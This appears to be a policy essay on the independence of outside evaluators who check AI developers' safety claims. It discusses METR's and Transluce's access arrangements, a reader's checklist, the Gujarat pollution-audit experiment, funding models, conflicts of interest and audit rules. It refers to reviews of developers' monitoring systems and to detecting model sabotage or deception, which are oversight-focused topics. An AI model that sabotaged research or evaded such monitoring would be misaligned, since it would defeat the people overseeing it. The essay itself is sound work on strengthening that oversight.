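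Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which offers wider access, drew a different objection. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. He expected a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up, since it would be reading as much as employees do while designing its own tests, and to leave something unreviewed. Krell still preferred the arrangement to having none. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both may be right. Six people could probably test one or two specific claims well, but if they reported no problems elsewhere at Anthropic, that would be very weak evidence that there were none.

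The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside evaluations, has tried to set a lower limit on such terms with AEF-1, a list of minimum operating conditions. Transluce has promised to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot, but has not quite promised that OpenAI's terms meet the standard. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare access at OpenAI and Anthropic without searching several announcements. Even terms that meet the standard may be too weak to support a particular claim, since a team could have every right it requires and still have too little time to find a rare kind of sabotage.

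### A checklist for reading an evaluator's report

- Find the exact claim the evaluators tested, in their words and not the company's. Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, so a favourable report won't mean that OpenAI's models are aligned.
- Note which models or systems they studied and when. METR and Redwood judged OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system while they worked.
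- Look for requests that the company refused. If the report doesn't mention any, check whether the evaluators had the right to disclose them.
- See who chose the staff they interviewed, and whether anyone could speak to them without the company's knowledge.
- Separate the evidence by origin. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report, Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Documents written before anyone planned a review are usually more trustworthy than answers written for the reviewers. A test that the evaluators ran themselves is normally better than either.
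- Read the redaction statement. A good one appears in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies. It says that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of them removed anything else that was important to METR's conclusions. A report with no statement may still have redactions, as the public summary of METR and Redwood's pilot could have had.
- Decide whether the missing evidence could reverse the conclusion. In METR's November report, the published benchmark trend gives readers some independent reason to believe in the speed-up, but they have to trust METR about the bottlenecks.
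- Check what the evaluators left unexamined. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of its report. A reader could easily take METR's silence on the point for approval.
- If the evaluators found nothing wrong, look for an estimate of how often their method would have caught a real problem, ideally from staged cases.
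- Look for disagreement within the team. Scripps News reported some disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team, although the group concluded that Anthropic's rate of improvement had doubled. A reader learns more from a report that admits such disagreement than from a unanimous summary that hides it.
- Compare the company's announcement with the report. If the company quotes one reassuring sentence, read the paragraph it came from.

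## Paying evaluators and keeping them independent

Evaluators who hope a company will hire them again may soften their report, so the company may get a gentler one without redacting anything.

Suppose an evaluation firm earns $500,000 a year from one developer, which is 90 percent likely to renew the contract after a favourable report and 50 percent likely after a harsh one. A harsh report then costs the firm $200,000 on average in the next year alone. Its staff can avoid that loss without lying, by settling a few doubtful cases in the developer's favour or describing a worrying result as a topic for later research. Even if every evaluator is incorruptible, developers can replace strict firms with lenient ones, and after a few years the lenient firms will have most of the business.

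### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

The formal rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for filing false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors probably weren't taking all the readings.

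Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for two years. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
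- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random fifth of the readings again, at the same places and typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the rechecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so the average stayed the same.

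Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the legal limit for suspended particulate matter (the dust and soot in a plant's exhaust), but the rechecks found 59 percent of them over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, low enough to look legal but not so low as to look suspicious, compared with 19 percent of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

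The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers assigned and paid them than at their other plants. This suggests that the improvement didn't come just from better auditors taking the better-paid work.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because their waste water was cleaner. The dirtiest plants made most of the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened to close a plant or had its power cut off in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where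 it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the effect is uncertain, since capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the treated plants when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that paying for accuracy had a separate effect, but they hadn't randomised that change separately. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses its auditor, the plant can pick a lenient one, and if nobody rechecks the readings, an auditor can collect a higher fee and do no more work than before.

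The study estimates the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but describes these numbers as far from definitive. The reform lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the rechecks might have started colluding with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI research

A funder can copy most of this in a programme on planted flaws by choosing the evaluators itself, paying them a fixed fee that covers the cost of the work, and having a second team rerun the performers' software on some of the same models. If the two teams' scores differ, somebody has made a mistake or cheated. Gujarat's old system failed even though it had certification and compulsory rotation, which are two of the most common proposals for AI evaluators.

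The comparison is weaker for claims that nobody can check against a known answer. The dust in a factory's exhaust can be measured, and two competent people with the same equipment should get about the same figure. If METR reports that it found no sign of sabotage in OpenAI's training, another team might look in the same places, miss the same thing and agree. Paying evaluators to match the rechecks could do harm here, because it would reward them for guessing what the second team will say. A funder could instead pay a bonus for catching staged cases, where somebody knows the right answer.

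Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and any of them could in principle measure smokestack emissions. Only a handful of groups can judge a developer's internal monitors, and their skills differ widely, so a random draw might send an interpretability question to a team that has never worked on one. A funder could instead draw at random from a shortlist of two or three qualified groups, which would at least stop performers from choosing their own evaluators.

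If a funder randomly rechecks one verdict in five, an evaluator that delivers only four verdicts a year has a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) of going a year without a recheck. Rechecking part of every evaluation is safer.

The Gujarat regulator could close a plant, which is probably why accurate reports changed the plants' behaviour. An ARPA-style funder has similar power over its performers because it can cut off their funding. Nobody has comparable power over a developer that chose to let evaluators in, so a more honest report on OpenAI or Anthropic might change less than the Gujarat results suggest.

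### Who should pay

When the programme's funder pays the evaluators, as at ARPA agencies, they don't depend on the performers. But they do depend on the programme manager, who wants the programme to succeed and may hire evaluators for the next one. This gives them the same incentive as the Gujarat auditors, but it is weaker because a manager also gains from dropping a bad method early. An agency can weaken it further by having another office, such as a chief of testing, choose the evaluators and renew their contracts.

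When the developer pays, money can arrive quickly, but the developer usually also chooses the evaluator. Anthropic told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. If the policy for new evaluators applies to Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic already pays, Anthropic will have the right to approve Faculty's report.

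Payment in advance helps a little. In 2008 New York's attorney general and credit rating agencies agreed that the agencies would get their fees upfront, so that a company couldn't withhold payment over a bad rating. The agencies could still lose the company's next contract.

Changing who pays the evaluator might help more. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

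For AI, the closest thing to an investor may be an insurer. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for audits of AI companies. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he expects insurers to demand independent evaluations before they cover companies that rely heavily on AI. An insurer would lose money if the evaluator missed a serious fault, so it would want an accurate report. But insurers price risks from past claims, and few past claims involve models that covertly sabotage research.

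Philanthropic funding lets evaluators work without taking fees from anyone they evaluate. FAR.AI, the nonprofit whose researchers helped with AISI's sandbagging exercise, writes in *We are committed to transparency* that it relies on such funding to stay independent. But donors can stop giving, and they can have conflicts of interest too.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for a shared fund. The leading AI developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The plan's precedent is an association that more than 20 business owners founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. That association became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies.

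Under one proposal, each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund that pays assessors. Companies were then spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have contributed roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set minimum qualifications for assessors, and rotate those who work with a single company. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

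Under this plan, as in the Gujarat reform, neither the choice of assessor nor the fee would depend on the company under review. But it leaves out the routine rechecks that Duflo and colleagues thought essential. A levy on capital spending would fall most heavily on companies that build their own data centres, while a developer that rents its computers might pay much less. Charging developers for the computing power they use, whoever owns the machines, would be fairer.

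The bigger weakness is that contributions would be voluntary. If assessors published several damaging reports, the companies might all pay less the next year, which would cut funding for the whole profession at once. The fund could require five years of contributions in advance, or a government could make contributions compulsory.

The state can also fund evaluators from taxes, as Britain does for AISI. This removes the companies' influence over the budget but gives ministers more influence over it.

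| Who pays | Who usually chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The programme's funder | The programme manager | The manager wants the programme to succeed |
| The developer | The developer | The evaluator needs the next contract |
| Philanthropists | The evaluator chooses its work, and the developer decides on access | Donors may hold stakes or leave |
| A pooled fund | The fund | Companies can stop contributing unless the levy is compulsory |
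| The state | A public body | Ministers control the budget |

For a safety research programme, the funder should normally pay the evaluators, since it already pays the performers and can write the test into their contracts. A pooled fund makes more sense for checking developers' claims about their own systems, since those checks often have no outside funder.

### Compute, desks and access

METR and Transluce refuse fees from the developers they evaluate, but both accept help in kind. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace for Transluce's pilot there. Anthropic supplied equipment and desks for the six METR staff in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

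Free model credits can be worth a lot. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that an attacker stole a key to METR's account for public models and used about $600,000 of free credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice at the time, partly because its own experiments use so much computing and partly because it wasn't paying the bill. Even without paying an evaluator, a developer that gives credits on this scale could hurt it by withdrawing them.

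Evaluators could treat different kinds of help from developers differently. A desk in the developer's building and laptops that never leave it are mostly security measures, and they wouldn't lead an evaluator to write a kinder report. Free credits for public models are a real subsidy, but an evaluator can buy credits with its donors' money. Donors can't buy access to unreleased models, so an evaluator that bought its own credits would still depend on the developer for that access. Until evaluators can afford their own credits, they could publish the value of the credits each company gives them.

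### Conflicts that don't involve a fee

**Equity.** Many skilled evaluators used to work at AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often still hold shares they can't sell for some time. An evaluator with $1 million of OpenAI shares has a reason to go easy on OpenAI and perhaps to be hard on Anthropic, so a rule that covers only shares in the company under review would miss conflicts involving its competitors. Someone who can't sell should work on other evaluations until they can.

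**Job moves.** An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a similar reason to be lenient. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which evaluators can't join a company they have judged. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on company accounts, puts the penalty on the audit firm. The firm can't audit a listed company if one of that company's top executives worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year, so the colleagues left behind have a reason to care who leaves. A small AI evaluation organization could lose a major part of its work under such a rule, and a long cooling-off period might deter recruits. Requiring evaluators to stop judging a company as soon as they start discussing a job there is much less disruptive and covers the period when the temptation is strongest.

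Researchers who write a paper with a developer come to share its methods and, to some extent, its reputation. Apollo has this conflict of interest over the anti-scheming training it worked on with OpenAI. A programme can bar people from judging a method they helped develop while still letting them evaluate the company's other work.

A firm that helps fix a model has a reason to find no problems when it later evaluates that model. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Koivula and Tlaie write that the firm ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act now restricts what other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Goodfire combines similar roles at OpenAI.

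Evaluators can tell developers what is wrong and remain independent. AISI, for example, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards, and no fee depended on whether OpenAI fixed them. A conflict of interest arises when the evaluator earns money from the repair or has to judge whether its own repair worked.

In September 2026, the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR ultimately depends on money tied to Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without checking whether it was true. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Forbes put the stake at no more than 0.8 percent of the company, which could be worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Bass alleged that this wealth helps finance foundations that support METR. Moskovitz has said that the shares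 are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Bass also named Coefficient Giving as a funder, but its head, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares didn't go to his organisation.

Bass also described METR's reviews of Anthropic as curiously positive, which is hard to reconcile with METR's criticisms of the company in May and November. The general worry is still reasonable, because a foundation that holds shares in a developer has more money to give away when the developer does well. Readers of a favourable report will want to know whether such a foundation paid for the evaluators.

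In research programmes, the more common conflict of interest is a donor that funds both the research teams and their evaluators. If a foundation has given $10 million to an interpretability group and $1 million to the people testing its tool, an unfavourable result will make the larger grant look like a mistake. Some evaluators also take money from people inside the industry. AVERI's donors include employees of leading AI companies, whom Brundage describes as people who want more accountability. His description is probably accurate, and the source of the money matters less while AVERI campaigns for audits and leaves others to carry them out.

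In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) compares METR's disclosed social ties with the rules for accountants, who generally count as conflicted if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from judging Anthropic under such rules, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The comparison is a little unfair because a large accounting firm can replace a conflicted auditor, while METR has few people to choose from. But METR could apply the accountants' rule to the six people inside Anthropic, even if it can't apply it to the whole organisation.

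Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators have discussed a rule to stop teams embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The rule would make leaks less likely, but if it applied to whole organisations, each evaluator could work with only one company at a time and would lose the chance to compare two. A ban on the same person working at both would protect most of the secrets with less damage.

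### The White House accord and the state laws

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Kumari, in *US AI accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models in training and in use, to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that its controls work, and to have an independent board committee oversee the whole system.

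The third of these commitments covers what evaluators would call oversight claims, so it could create a lot of work for them. But the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from the accreditation rules she recommends, but she is right about the gap. Gujarat's auditors at least needed a certificate that could be taken away.

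The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The companies being assessed would then write the rules for their assessors, unless they invite others to help. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the separate nonprofit body, created under Sarbanes-Oxley, that decides who can audit listed companies in America, investigates those auditors and can fine them.

Some states are going further than voluntary promises. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

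A legal duty creates steady demand for evaluators, which voluntary agreements can't guarantee, but it doesn't make their reports accurate. If a developer must buy an audit every year and can choose the auditor, the result will look a lot like Gujarat before the experiment. Private certifiers that compete for developers' fees would face the same temptation to please their clients, and developers would have more reason to look for a lenient one if certification gave them legal protection. A state could avoid much of this by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a fee it collects from every developer.

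### Rules for a safety research programme

A funder could put these rules into the contracts of a programme like the invented one on planted flaws. The numbers are suggestions.

1. The funder chooses the evaluation team, through an office that doesn't manage the programme. Performers can object to a named person for a stated reason, but they have no veto.
2. The fee covers the full cost of the work and is the same whatever the verdict. The funder pays it even if the programme ends early because of the results.
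3. Evaluators accept no money from performers or from companies that use the performers' methods. If they accept computing credits, they publish the value and the giver.
4. Nobody on the team holds shares or options in a performer, or in a direct competitor of one.
5. Anyone who begins job talks with a performer steps aside the same day, and nobody joins a performer within a year of judging it.
6. Nobody judges a method that they helped to develop or wrote about jointly with its inventors in the past three years.
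7. Evaluators can describe a fault to a performer, in writing and with a copy to every team, but can't sell a repair until two years after the programme ends.
8. An evaluator publishes the name of any donor who provides more than a tenth of its income, along with that donor's known holdings in AI companies and grants to performers.
9. A second team, chosen separately, reruns every tool on a random fifth of the test models, without seeing the first team's scores.
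10. The same evaluation team serves for the whole programme and then sits out the next one.

The rerun is cheap because the models already exist. In a round with 200 models, the second team would retest 40 chosen at random. If someone had altered one tool's results for ten of the 200 models, the sample would include at least one of those ten about 90 percent of the time.

The last rule is a compromise. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. Building a secret set of flawed models takes months, so changing teams every year would waste much of the testing budget.

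These rules might leave a funder with nobody to hire if applied strictly, because the field is small and its best people have worked together. The funder should be able to grant exceptions if it publishes each one, with the reason, before the test begins. Readers can then decide how much the connection matters. Having once shared an office with the performer matters much more if the evaluator must judge which transcripts count as deception than if software does the scoring.
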